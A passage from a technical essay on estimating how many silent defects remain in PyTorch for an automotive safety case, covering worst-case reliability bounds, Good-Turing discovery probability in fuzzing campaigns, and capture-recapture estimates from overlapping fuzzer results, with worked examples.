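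Fuzzing is still useful. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google uses on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months, the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, and each found many that the other had not. A discovery curve for either system would therefore have estimated only the vulnerabilities that system could find.

These are mostly security bugs, and the radare2 reports came with crash logs. An AI agent can easily confirm that it has found a bug when the program crashes, but a silent defect causes no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses this harder case by studying logic bugs, which violate the implicit rules for how a program should work and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models, and the simplest worked best. If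 such methods work on numerical code, large batches of silent defects in frameworks may still be reported.

Suppose this happens in the fourth year of the example, and people report 80 defects instead of the predicted 13. No Goel-Okumoto curve with a finite total fits 60, 36, 22 and 80 better than a straight line does. The engineer can fit a new curve from year four onwards, but one year of data can't show a decline. The carmaker gets a better PyTorch if the developers fix the defects, but its estimate of 32 was too low. Bennée expects the reports to subside eventually, since static analysers, sanitisers and fuzzers all caused similar disruption when they were new. That may happen, but the radare2 case suggests that a second AI search can find defects that the first missed.

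### A worst-case bound that needs no curve

In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield proposed using N to estimate how bad the remaining defects could be, given how long people have used the software and fixed whatever failed, instead of predicting when people will find those defects. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the short derivation.

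Take a defect that causes a failure in a fraction φ of runs. If developers remove it as soon as it fails, the chance that it is still there after t runs is about e^(−φt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after those runs is therefore:

φ × e^(−φt)

A defect with a high φ contributes little because developers have almost certainly removed it by then. One with a very low φ contributes little because it almost never fails. The worst case lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives (1 − φt) × e^(−φt) = 0, so the maximum is at φ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). The figures for 10,000 runs show how sharply it falls off on either side:

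| Share of runs in which the defect fails | Chance that it survives 10,000 runs | Expected contribution to the failure rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.000009 |

No defect can contribute more than the defect in the middle row, whatever its failure rate, so N defects together contribute at most N/(et). For a tool that starts with 32 silent defects, the bound after 10,000 runs is 32 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0012 failures per run. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows that the result holds for separate runs as well as for continuous time.

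The carmaker can use this bound without guessing q for each defect. The bound covers both easy and hard defects, so the mixture that made the Goel-Okumoto fit fail affects it only through N. But the carmaker still has to estimate N, and the bound is proportional to it. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is difficult to be sure a prior estimate is close to the true number. With the 260 defects of the two-group model, the bound would be about 0.01 per run. It also limits only the expected rate, so an unlucky project could have a higher one.

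Counting only dangerous defects makes N smaller. Bishop and Bloomfield mention some safety-related systems in which only 3 to 10% of defects were dangerous. If one in ten of the 32 could harm the pedestrian detector, the bound for dangerous failures would be about 0.00012 per run. They also consider the case where the expected number of dangerous defects is below one. If the engineers believe there is only a 10% chance that any exists, which would be hard to justify for a large framework, the chance of ever suffering a dangerous failure can't exceed 10%, however many runs follow.

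If failure rates are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve of width σ, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a limit of N/(σ√(2π) × t). For complex software σ is typically 2 or 3, which makes this limit two or three times lower than the general one, or between 0.0004 and 0.0006 per run in the example. Bishop and Bloomfield attribute the log-normal shape to branching in programs. A piece of code runs only if a series of conditions is met, and multiplying many varied probabilities together tends to produce a log-normal distribution. Frameworks also branch a great deal, on data type, device and memory layout, so the explanation may apply to them too, but there seems to be no published σ for PyTorch.

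All these versions assume that the mix of uses stays the same. Bishop gives the example of a toy program with two branches of equal length. In testing, 99% of runs take one branch, but in use the runs split evenly between the two. If faults are spread evenly through the code and each fails in proportion to how often its code runs, the average bound rises by a factor of 17. That would raise the carmaker's 0.0012 to about 0.02. A team that compiles for an unusual chip faces much the same problem if nearly all previous runs used common chips.

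Silent defects cause the most trouble for the assumption that developers correct a fault as soon as it fails. Let d be the share of failures that a user recognises and reports. People then discover the defect at the rate dφ instead of φ, although it still does damage at the rate φ. Its expected contribution becomes:

φ × e^(−dφt)

The maximum moves to φ = 1/(dt), and the bound for N defects becomes N/(edt). Bishop and Bloomfield make the same correction by multiplying the original bound by the number of failures that occur before developers correct the fault, which is 1/d on average.

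If users notice one failure in 100, the carmaker's bound rises a hundredfold, from 0.0012 to about 0.12 per run, because a defect can cause many failures before anyone reports it. In the running example, a defect with a trigger probability of 0.01, which would be intolerable in most products if it spoiled every run it affected, is active in about 100 of the 10,000 runs. If each of those runs goes wrong and has a 1% chance of leading to a report, there is still a 37% chance that the defect goes unreported.

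Using a single average value of d in the correction can make the bound too low. Suppose users notice 1.9% of the failures from half of the 32 defects and 0.1% of those from the other half. The average is still 1%, but the bound rises from 0.12 to about 0.62 per run, and nearly all of it comes from the second half. Nobody has measured d for silent defects in a framework, and it probably varies between defects by far more than in this example. If no user ever recognises a defect, its d is zero and there is no bound, because the defect can remain after any number of runs.

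## Reading residual risk from a single fuzzing campaign

A fuzzer can find failures without relying on users to notice them. To test a deep learning library, it builds small programs by picking a few operators, choosing shapes, data types and memory layouts for the arrays, and filling them with random numbers. It then runs each program in two ways, for instance with and without torch.compile, and flags crashes and outputs that differ by more than the tolerance. One continuous run, or campaign, can cover millions of programs. Suppose the carmaker runs a million tests on its version of PyTorch and the fuzzer flags nothing. The carmaker would like to turn that result into a probability.

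### Behaviours as species

An ecologist who traps insects never catches every species, but if many species turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. *STADS* (Software Testing as Species Discovery; Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to programs. Each test is like a trapped insect, and its species are the behaviours the tester chooses to record. A test shows exactly one species if the tester records its path through the code, but many if the tester records the lines of code it runs.

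The discovery probability is the chance that the next generated test shows a species that no earlier test has shown. The Good-Turing estimate of it goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code:

discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of singletons, which are species that appeared in exactly one test. If 20 behaviours each appeared in exactly one of the carmaker's million tests, the estimate is 20 / 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. The carmaker can expect the next new behaviour after about 50,000 more tests.

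The formula works because a singleton would have been a new discovery if its test had come last. Suppose each test shows one species, and species i comes up with probability pᵢ. The expected number of singletons after n tests is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all species. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that a test shows a species that n − 1 other tests did not show. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many species exist or how rare they are.

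The count of 20 singletons is partly due to chance. If it varies as random counts usually do, the 95% range is about 12 to 31, or 1.2 to 3.1 in 100,000. A general proof that Böhme cites gives a much weaker guarantee. It shows that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which for a million tests still allows a typical error of 0.001, or 50 times the estimate.

Böhme's main example is a week-long campaign on a JPEG decoder with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million tests and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated discovery probability was about 7 in a million. At that rate, AFL should have found a new path about every minute and a half, but its display showed that it had found the last one 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours and 124.8 million tests, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes, but AFL had found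 the last new path 31 seconds earlier. A tester relying on the display might have stopped at 12 hours and continued at 24, although the estimates supported the opposite.

### From a new behaviour to a new defect

To get from behaviours to defects, Böhme classifies each test by both its path and whether it exposed an error. A path that gives correct results for some inputs and wrong results for others then counts as two species. If no test has exposed an error, every species with a wrong result is still undiscovered. The chance that the next test exposes a defect therefore can't exceed the discovery probability, which is about 2 in 100,000 for the carmaker.

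The estimate is an upper limit on the failure rate only if every defect appears as a new species the first time it produces a wrong result, which requires the oracle to detect that result. If the oracle misses it, the test falls into the same species as correct results on the same path, and f₁ may not change. Suppose one test in 500 triggers a defect that shifts the output by slightly less than the tolerance. The campaign then contains about 2,000 wrong results, but the estimate is still 2 in 100,000, and the true failure rate is 100 times higher.

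With an oracle that recognised every wrong result, the carmaker could get a tighter limit without counting species. If a million independent tests produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. Counting species is more useful once a campaign finds defects, because the defects can be the species. If a million tests have found 12 distinct silent defects, and four of them appeared in only one test each, the chance that the next test reveals a thirteenth is about 4 in a million.

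None of these figures bounds N, the number of silent defects left in the tool. For example, 500 defects that each affect one generated test in a billion would add only 5 in 10 million to the discovery probability.

### How accurate the estimates are

Böhme built the estimates into AFL and ran ten campaigns of 100 hours on each of six open-source programs, which ranged from 44,000 to 3.5 million lines of code. The main check concerned the total number of paths that the fuzzer could ever find, which Böhme estimated with Chao1, a formula that uses the species seen once and twice. The totals for four of the programs, worked out from Böhme's average path counts and coverage percentages and then rounded, are as follows:

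| Program | Estimated total after 6 hours | Estimated total after 100 hours | Paths found by 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json (JSON parser) | 2,650 | 2,670 | 2,665 |
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 3,370 | 2,580 | 2,568 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 1,210 | 1,630 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 (XML parser) | 8,850 | 11,600 | 7,656 |

Because the true totals are unknown, Böhme judged the estimates for each program against the estimate after 100 hours. They came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours for four of the six programs, and took 48 hours for OpenSSL and libxml2. The 100-hour estimate seems a safe reference for the JSON parser, where discoveries had nearly stopped, but it is doubtful for libxml2, where the average count had reached 10,846 paths when Böhme let the campaigns run to 800 hours. Böhme tested the Good-Turing estimate itself only by comparing runs. Ten runs on the same program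 agreed to within a factor of ten, which shows that the estimate is repeatable but not that it is correct.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, estimated the discovery probability after n tests, then checked the estimate by running n more and counting how many reached new code. On eight programs, f₁/n was mostly too high. Here f₁ is the number of singletons, the pieces of code reached by exactly one test, and a single test can reach many new pieces together. In their made-up illustration, the 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. In such cases, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new pieces of code per test.

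The remedy is to count the tests that contain at least one singleton. In the illustration there are three, so the estimate is 0.03. In one 24-hour campaign on FreeType, a font library, 425 singletons came from 59 tests, and 58 of the next n tests reached new code. The correction was less accurate on the image library libpng, where the corrected count after six hours was nine and the actual number was one. Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. The usual estimate errs on the safe side here, but a tester who waited for it to fall below a threshold would waste about seven times as much time as one who used the corrected estimate.

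Estimates of the total reachable code have weaker support. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, a registered report (a plan published before the results), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) proposed testing 12 estimators on 100 artificial programs whose reachable code is known. They also planned to group the same fuzzing data from 32 real programs into longer or shorter time blocks, which shouldn't change a sound estimate. The report cites as a warning a 2024 study of a related problem in which such regrouping made the estimates unreliable.

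Researchers disagree even on whether estimates of the total are too low or too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), another registered report, says that earlier evaluations found them systematically too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), a later paper with the same two lead authors, says they are often too high. In that paper, the best-fitting of six statistical distributions, fitted to data from seven programs, gave no better estimates than the existing methods. The discovery probability is easier to estimate than the total, because a species too rare to count also adds almost nothing to the chance of a discovery, but a carmaker that wants N needs something closer to the total.

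### Why the bound does not carry over to silent defects

The carmaker's estimate is a probability per generated test, but its safety claim is about releases. The estimate can't be converted into a probability per release because the generated tests don't resemble the detector's training and build. Böhme states that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, at the frequencies at which it generates them. For example, if a compiler fuzzer favours programs with loops, its estimates are valid only where loops are equally common.

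Suppose the detector's first layer uses a combination of data type, memory layout and array size that the fuzzer generates once in two million tests. A campaign of a million tests will probably miss this combination, which adds almost nothing to the discovery probability. But the detector uses it in every training step, so if the combination triggers a silent defect, the trigger probability q for this project is 1. Most fuzzers also leave the operating system and hardware fixed, so a campaign on a desktop GPU provides little evidence about the chip in the vehicle. Long campaigns don't remove such gaps. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that researchers were still reporting new vulnerabilities in Exiv2, an image metadata library, after it had been in Google's continuous fuzzing service for more than three years.

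A carmaker could reduce the mismatch by generating tests from the layers and settings of its own models. Böhme's framework allows this, as long as the generator doesn't change during the campaign.

Most modern fuzzers change as they run. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further tests, so undiscovered species near that input become more likely to turn up. In the JPEG campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, but then it surged, reaching 5,392 by the end of the week. Böhme argues that the effect fades as discoveries slow down, and the later part of that campaign supports this. But Lee and Böhme note that f₁/n comes out too low for adaptive fuzzers, which would make a safety argument understate the remaining risk. They switched off AFL's feedback for their main experiments, and a carmaker could do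 the same, though its fuzzer would then find less. Lebar's fuzzer for Nvidia's compiler, which AI models kept adjusting, would be harder to handle because each adjustment starts a new distribution. The agents that read LLVM's code weren't drawing random tests, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

The oracle is the hardest of these problems to fix. For C programs, testers can compile in sanitizers, which turn memory errors into crashes, but there is no equivalent for wrong numbers. Comparing compiled with uncompiled code misses differences within the tolerance, and it also misses a faulty library routine that both versions call. The fuzzer may then execute the defect thousands of times without anyone noticing. A longer campaign makes the result more misleading, because f₁/n keeps falling while the rate of unrecognised failures stays at, say, one in 500.

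### The case for ignoring the number, and a reply

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) concludes that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about what remains undiscovered. The argument rests partly on Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine which programs eventually stop. A procedure that could label every state of every program as secure or insecure would make this possible, so it cannot exist either. Real computers are finite, but the number of possible states of 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits, so checking them all is infeasible. Spring sees no reason to doubt that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice, and recommends investing in fast patching and resilient systems.

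Spring also raises two statistical objections. First, it is often unclear whether two crashing tests reveal the same vulnerability. Second, hidden populations are usually estimated by capture-recapture, as when researchers catch fish in a lake twice and count the repeats. This method assumes an independence that program outputs lack.

The theoretical argument rules out a complete list of vulnerabilities, but f₁/n doesn't require one. Duplicates are a serious problem when the species are defects, since merging two of the carmaker's four singletons would change the estimate, but they matter much less when the species are code paths, which software can tell apart mechanically. The independence objection applies to comparing two searches, whereas a fuzzer without feedback draws its tests independently by design. Spring's scepticism therefore seems justified for N but too broad for the discovery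 probability.

Böhme had already made the practical case for such estimates in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), which describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme proposes that certifiers instead set a threshold for the discovery probability. The estimate then approximates the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources than the assessor will find something the assessor missed.

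That interpretation suits security better than silent defects, because an attacker may run the same fuzzer, whereas the detector's training run does not resemble fuzzing. The estimate is still sensible for deciding when to stop. At 2 in 100,000, another million tests should reveal at most about 20 new behaviours on average. If one new behaviour in 50 leads to a confirmed defect, the carmaker would be paying for at least 2.5 million tests per defect. It can compare that cost with the cost of a better oracle or a different fuzzer, and stop the campaign when the alternative is cheaper.

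## Using the overlap between fuzzers to estimate what all of them missed

If the carmaker switches to a different fuzzer, it can compare the second list of defects with the first. If the second fuzzer mostly finds the same defects, such tools could probably find few others, but a small overlap suggests that many more remain. Capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake from how many are caught twice, can use the overlap to estimate how many of these defects both fuzzers missed.

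### From two lists to a total

Suppose fuzzer A finds n_A silent defects in the carmaker's version of PyTorch, fuzzer B finds n_B, and m defects appear on both lists. If the searches are independent and every defect is equally easy to find, A's share of B's list should be about the same as A's share of all N defects:

m / n_B ≈ n_A / N

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N ≈ n_A × n_B / m

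Suppose the carmaker's first fuzzer has found 12 silent defects and a second one finds 10, four of which the first had also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the fuzzers have found 18 different defects, which leaves about 12 that neither has found.

According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills brought the method to software in 1972. He planted artificial defects in a program and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which makes testers look more thorough than they are. In 1973, Basin compared the defects two testers found without planting any, as the carmaker would do with two fuzzers.

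### Chao's lower bound

With more than two tools, an engineer can use a formula that needs only f₁, the number of defects that exactly one tool found, and f₂, the number that exactly two tools found. Chao and Colwell derive it in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality* (2017). Let pᵢ be the chance that any one of T equally good tools finds defect i. The expected numbers of defects that no tool, one tool and two tools find are:

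f₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)^T

f₁ = Σ T × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(T−1)

f₂ = Σ ½T(T − 1) × pᵢ² × (1 − pᵢ)^(T−2)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, links the three:

(f₁ / T)² ≤ f₀ × f₂ / (½T(T − 1))

Solving for f₀ gives a lower bound on the number of defects that every tool missed:

f₀ ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal if all defects are equally easy to find. Chao and Colwell show that the bound is close to the true number under a weaker condition, which is that the defects no tool found are about as hard to find as those only one tool found. Easy defects hardly affect this because several tools find them.

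In the carmaker's example, 14 defects are on only one list and four are on both, so the bound is ½ × 14² / 8, or about 12 missed defects, as before. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% range of about 21 to 66 for the total number of defects. That range accounts only for chance variation in which defects the fuzzers found.

Managers already use such estimates to decide when to end a round of testing. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives a small example in which six batches of bug reports contain 12 different bugs. Seven of the bugs appear in only one batch, and two appear in exactly two. A formula related to Chao's predicts 24 bugs in total, while Chao's own bound would be about 22.

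### What the assumptions do to the answer

The estimates depend on three assumptions: the searches are independent, the defects are equally catchable, and somebody has correctly worked out which finds are the same defect. Suppose two fuzzers each find 20 of 100 silent defects. Breaking one assumption at a time changes the two-list estimate as follows:

| Situation | Common finds | Estimate (true number: 100) |
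|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 4 | 100 |
| Each fuzzer has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy defects and a 5% chance for each of 80 hard ones | 13 | 31 |
| Both fuzzers use the same oracle, which can reveal only 40 of the defects | 10 | 40 |
| Each fuzzer specialises in a different half of the defects, with 17 finds in its own half and 3 in the other | 2 | 200 |
| Engineers overlook two of the four matches | 2 | 200 |

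An engineer who has only the two lists can't tell which row applies. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains why in general terms. In the carmaker's example, only fuzzer A found eight of the defects, only B found six, and both found four. The number that both missed is θ × 8 × 6 / 4, where θ measures how strongly finding a defect with A is associated with finding it with B. If the searches are independent, θ is 1 and both missed 12 defects. They missed 36 if θ is 3, and four if θ is one third. All three values fit the observed counts exactly.

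With five tools, an engineer can learn more about how particular tools overlap, but must always make an assumption about the one association that involves all five at once. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) found that an estimate's accuracy depends heavily on whether this kind of assumption is true.

Spring's objection that program outputs lack the independence capture-recapture requires is therefore fair. Measuring how much the dependence affects the estimates requires cases where the true number of defects is known. Briand and colleagues compared six estimators on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which professionals at a NASA centre had inspected separately. Most of the estimators gave numbers that were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough to use, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times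 the true number. With four or more, the best results came from estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

### Five fuzzers and 77 known bugs

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on silent defects in torch.compile in April 2026, although they aimed to compare fuzzers rather than estimate N. They found 116 confirmed bugs among 2,542 closed issues that mentioned torch.compile. Most of the other issues were feature requests, crashes or problems elsewhere. Matching reports was a substantial part of the work, because 34 of the 160 that developers had confirmed were duplicates. For the comparison, they kept the 77 bugs that had an identifiable patch and that they could reproduce on a released version with an ordinary processor or GPU.

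They ran five fuzzers on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7. NNSmith and NeuRI generate models from rules about which operators fit together. Opera reuses tests that people wrote for deep learning libraries. WhiteFox uses language models to study the compiler's optimisation code, and DeepConstr uses them to work out which inputs an operator accepts.

Testers can match a crash to a bug report by comparing error messages, but a wrong result produces no error message, so Li and colleagues used the developers' patches instead. They took every program on which a tool had reported a wrong result and ran it on torch.compile just before and just after the patch for a given bug. If the result was wrong before and right after, the tool had found that bug. They then checked each match by hand. The count is still imperfect because two of the detected bugs had the same root cause, an unsuitable setting for the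 GCC compiler.

NeuRI and WhiteFox each found 12 of the 77 bugs, DeepConstr found six, and Opera and NNSmith each found four. These 38 detections covered only 26 different bugs, so the five tools together missed 51.

Suppose somebody knew only these results and had to guess the size of the benchmark. If the tools were independent and the bugs equally catchable, a bug would escape NeuRI with probability 1 − 12/N, and likewise for the others. The number that escape all five tools should then equal the number not on the combined list:

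N × (1 − 12/N)² × (1 − 6/N) × (1 − 4/N)² = N − 26

The solution is N ≈ 38, about half the true number of 77. A likelihood calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 30 to 60, so chance is unlikely to explain the error. If five independent tools with these scores had searched 77 equally catchable bugs, they would have found 31 or 32 different ones on average, instead of the 26 actually found.

Chao's bound requires f₁ and f₂, the numbers of bugs found by exactly one tool and exactly two. The 38 detections cover 26 bugs, which leaves 12 repeat detections, so at most 12 bugs were found by more than one tool and at least 14 by only one. If 14 bugs were found by one tool and 12 by two, the estimated total is 33. But Li and colleagues also report that every tool found some bugs that no other tool did, and that seven of the 12 bugs were unique for NeuRI and WhiteFox, which apparently means seven of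 12 for each tool. That raises f₁ to at least 17 and the estimated total to at least 41. The estimate is very sensitive to how many tools found each bug. If 19 bugs were found by one tool, three by two, and four by three or more, it would be 74.

| Method | Estimated number of bugs |
|---|---|
| NeuRI and WhiteFox alone, with at most five common finds | 29 or more |
| All five scores, assuming equally catchable bugs | 38 |
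| Simple jackknife, which adds four fifths of the single finds to the 26 | 40 to 43 |
| Chao's bound | 41 or more |
| Actual size of the benchmark | 77 |

Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for inspections, but here its estimate still leaves out nearly half of the bugs. Chao's bound isn't strictly a lower bound here, because its derivation assumes that the tools are equally good. With scores this uneven, that assumption alone would raise the estimate of missed bugs by about 8%, which is small compared with the other errors.

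The carmaker also can't use the matching method for unknown defects, because it relies on patches, which exist only after developers have fixed a bug. For this reason, Li and colleagues didn't count the bugs the tools found outside the benchmark. With such a count, the 77 bugs could serve the same purpose as Mills's planted defects. If the tools had found 40 distinct silent bugs in addition to the 26 from the benchmark, their total would be 66, and the estimate for all silent bugs would be 66 × 77 / 26, or about 195. That would probably still be too low, since bugs that people have already reported are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

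### The bugs that left no trace in the overlap

Catchability varied widely between types of bug:

| Type of bug | Number in the benchmark | Number that at least one tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (wrong translation of a calculation) | 33 | 17 |
| Memory (wrong handling of shared or rearranged arrays) | 22 | 6 |
| Graph (wrong record of what the program does) | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Many of the missed operator and memory bugs were in code the fuzzers did test. For 13 of the 16 missed operator bugs, at least one tool had tried the right operator but not the extreme value or unusual parameter that triggers the bug. A longer campaign might have found some of these. Overlap gives at least a hint that such bugs exist, because similar ones are among the bugs found only once.

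The graph bugs are different because the tools had practically no chance of finding them. Four of the 15 required a different oracle. All five tools run a compiled model once and compare its output with the uncompiled version, but some bugs appear only when the model runs repeatedly, as in the counter example, where the first four outputs were correct and the fifth was wrong. The other 11 involved ordinary Python logic or changes to global settings, which the tools rarely include in the programs they generate.

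No overlap statistic could have revealed these 15 bugs. If Li and colleagues had left them out of the benchmark, the five scores would still be 12, 12, 6, 4 and 4, the combined total would still be 26, and every estimate in the earlier table would be the same. The same would be true if torch.compile had contained 1,500 graph bugs. Even without the graph bugs, the estimate of 38 is too low, because the benchmark contains 62 other bugs.

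Li and colleagues later built AlignGuard, which found 23 new bugs of this kind in newer versions. It uses a language model to extract the pattern that triggers each known bug, turns the pattern into rules for changing a program, and applies the rules to 341 working tests from PyTorch's own test suite. One rule looks for an array that shares memory with another and adds a step that overwrites part of it. Of the 23 new bugs, twelve were memory bugs, seven were operator bugs, one was a precision bug, and three were graph bugs, in which the compiled model drew different random numbers from the uncompiled one. PyTorch's developers marked 14 of the 23 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time the paper appeared.

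Li and colleagues removed known bugs from AlignGuard's results, so the 23 new bugs could not overlap with the 116 old ones. The two sets therefore can't be used as the two samples for an overlap estimate. The 23 could serve as one sample if somebody ran another tool, such as TransFuzz, on the same version and matched the bugs the two tools found.

### When no two tools find the same bug

An older benchmark shows how the formulas behave when there is little or no overlap. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) collected 627 bugs of all kinds, including crashes, that people had reported in TensorFlow and PyTorch between 2020 and 2022. Of these, 257 were in functions that at least one of three fuzzers could test. FreeFuzz found 10, DeepRel found 8 and DocTer found 4, and the paper reports totals of 22 detected and 235 missed.

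The three scores also add up to 22, so either no two fuzzers found the same bug, or the paper counted a bug once for each fuzzer that found it. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues assigned every bug to a single release, so two fuzzers can have found the same bug only on a release where both had hits. There were two such releases. On PyTorch 1.10.1, FreeFuzz had seven hits and DeepRel four, and on TensorFlow 2.4.0, DeepRel had one and DocTer two. At most five hits can therefore be repeats, four on PyTorch and one on TensorFlow, which leaves between 17 and 22 different bugs.

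The published results aren't enough to tell which figure is right. DeepRel extends FreeFuzz and starts from the same database of inputs, so it wouldn't be surprising if they found some of the same bugs. But no overlap wouldn't be surprising either, because two independent tools that found seven and four of the 42 testable bugs on PyTorch 1.10.1 would have none in common almost half the time.

The answer makes an enormous difference to the estimate. Without any common finds, the two-list formula divides by zero. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) simply excludes that case. Chao and Colwell give a substitute for Chao's bound when f₂ is zero:

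f₀ ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2

For three tools and 22 single finds, this gives 154 missed bugs, or 176 in total. If five of the hits were repeats, there would be 12 single and five double finds, and the ordinary bound would give a total of 27. Both totals are below 257, but whether five hits are duplicates changes the total by a factor of more than six.

The substitute formula can look more accurate than it is. Li and colleagues attribute each of the six memory bugs that the fuzzers found to a single tool. For six such bugs and five tools, the formula gives 12 missed bugs, which is not far from the true figure of 16. But it would give 12 from the same finds even if the tools had missed 1,600 bugs.

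### Shared oracles and specialised tools

Another experiment by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues shows how fuzzers that share a method can make a tool look almost free of bugs. They added the same simple generator of extreme inputs, mainly very large integers, to all three fuzzers. With large integers, the extended FreeFuzz and the extended DocTer each found 12 bugs that the original fuzzers had missed, and nine of these were common to both. The two-list estimate is therefore 12 × 12 / 9 = 16 bugs. The two fuzzers had found 15 different bugs between them, so the estimate implies that only one was left. That may be about right for bugs that such integers trigger, but more than 200 of the known bugs were still undetected.

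A shared oracle has the same effect even if the fuzzers generate different programs. If two fuzzers ignore differences smaller than the same tolerance, their overlap can at best estimate the number of defects that exceed it. If both use a crash oracle, the estimate contains no information about silent defects. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) describes a fuzzer that found 119 different bugs in GCC and Clang, on which torch.compile relies. Its oracle detects crashes and internal errors, but not programs that compile without errors and then give wrong answers. A large overlap between FunFuzz and another crash-finding fuzzer would suggest that the two had missed few crash bugs in GCC, but the carmaker couldn't use it to determine whether GCC had compiled the pedestrian detector correctly.

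Specialised tools push the estimate the other way. ∇Fuzz, from *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), tests the part of a framework that computes gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. It takes its inputs from FreeFuzz but has a new oracle, which runs the same function without computing gradients and with two different methods of computing them, then checks that the outputs and gradients agree. Developers of four frameworks confirmed 107 gradient bugs from ∇Fuzz, and existing fuzzers had detected none of them. An estimate based on FreeFuzz's bugs and these 107 would again require dividing by an overlap of zero.

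A single accidental match would be more misleading, because the formula would give an answer that looks usable. Suppose a framework has 20 operator bugs and 20 gradient bugs, and each of two specialised fuzzers finds 10 in its own field. If one bug happens to appear on both lists, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 1 = 100, but the true number is 40.

The two biases can partly cancel, but the carmaker cannot know by how much. A sensible precaution is to calculate a separate estimate for each kind of defect, using only tools that test for that kind. But the counts soon become very small. The tools found six memory bugs in torch.compile, and no two tools found the same one.

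### A floor for N

The estimate is usually too low when some defects are easier to catch than others, so the carmaker can use it as a rough floor for N if the fuzzers search for similar defects and somebody has matched their finds carefully. The only floor that doesn't depend on assumptions about overlap is the number of different confirmed defects, which is 18 in the carmaker's example. The estimate of 30 adds the 12 defects that both fuzzers probably missed.

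*Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) notes that Chao's lower bound can be far too low in very mixed populations, and raises it by using more of the data than the counts of species seen once or twice. But this improvement is for experiments with millions or billions of observations, and a comparison of five fuzzers produces a few dozen.

*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests estimating only the number of members of a population whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, instead of the total. It finds that this gives much smaller errors, even when the researcher wants to know the total. The carmaker could similarly estimate how many defects have at least a 5% chance of being found by a fuzzer of a given type. That number is clear and useful for planning tests, but it leaves out defects like the 15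 graph bugs.

A lower bound can still correct an estimate that is too optimistic. If a discovery curve gives an estimate of 32 undiscovered silent defects and the overlap between two well-matched fuzzers gives 80, the carmaker should distrust the curve. An overlap estimate of 12 undiscovered defects, however, is no reason to lower N from 200 in the running example. Replacing 200 with 30 would reduce the calculated bound on uncaught harmful corruption from 0.02 to 0.003 per release, but 0.003 would not be a valid upper bound, because the calculation requires an upper bound on N.

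## Injecting faults to learn how often a defect corrupts a model

The running example assumes a corruption probability, c, of 0.1, meaning that one triggered defect in ten changes the pedestrian detector enough to matter for safety. Counting defects doesn't test this assumption, but the carmaker could measure c by deliberately putting defects into PyTorch, training the detector with each one and examining the result.

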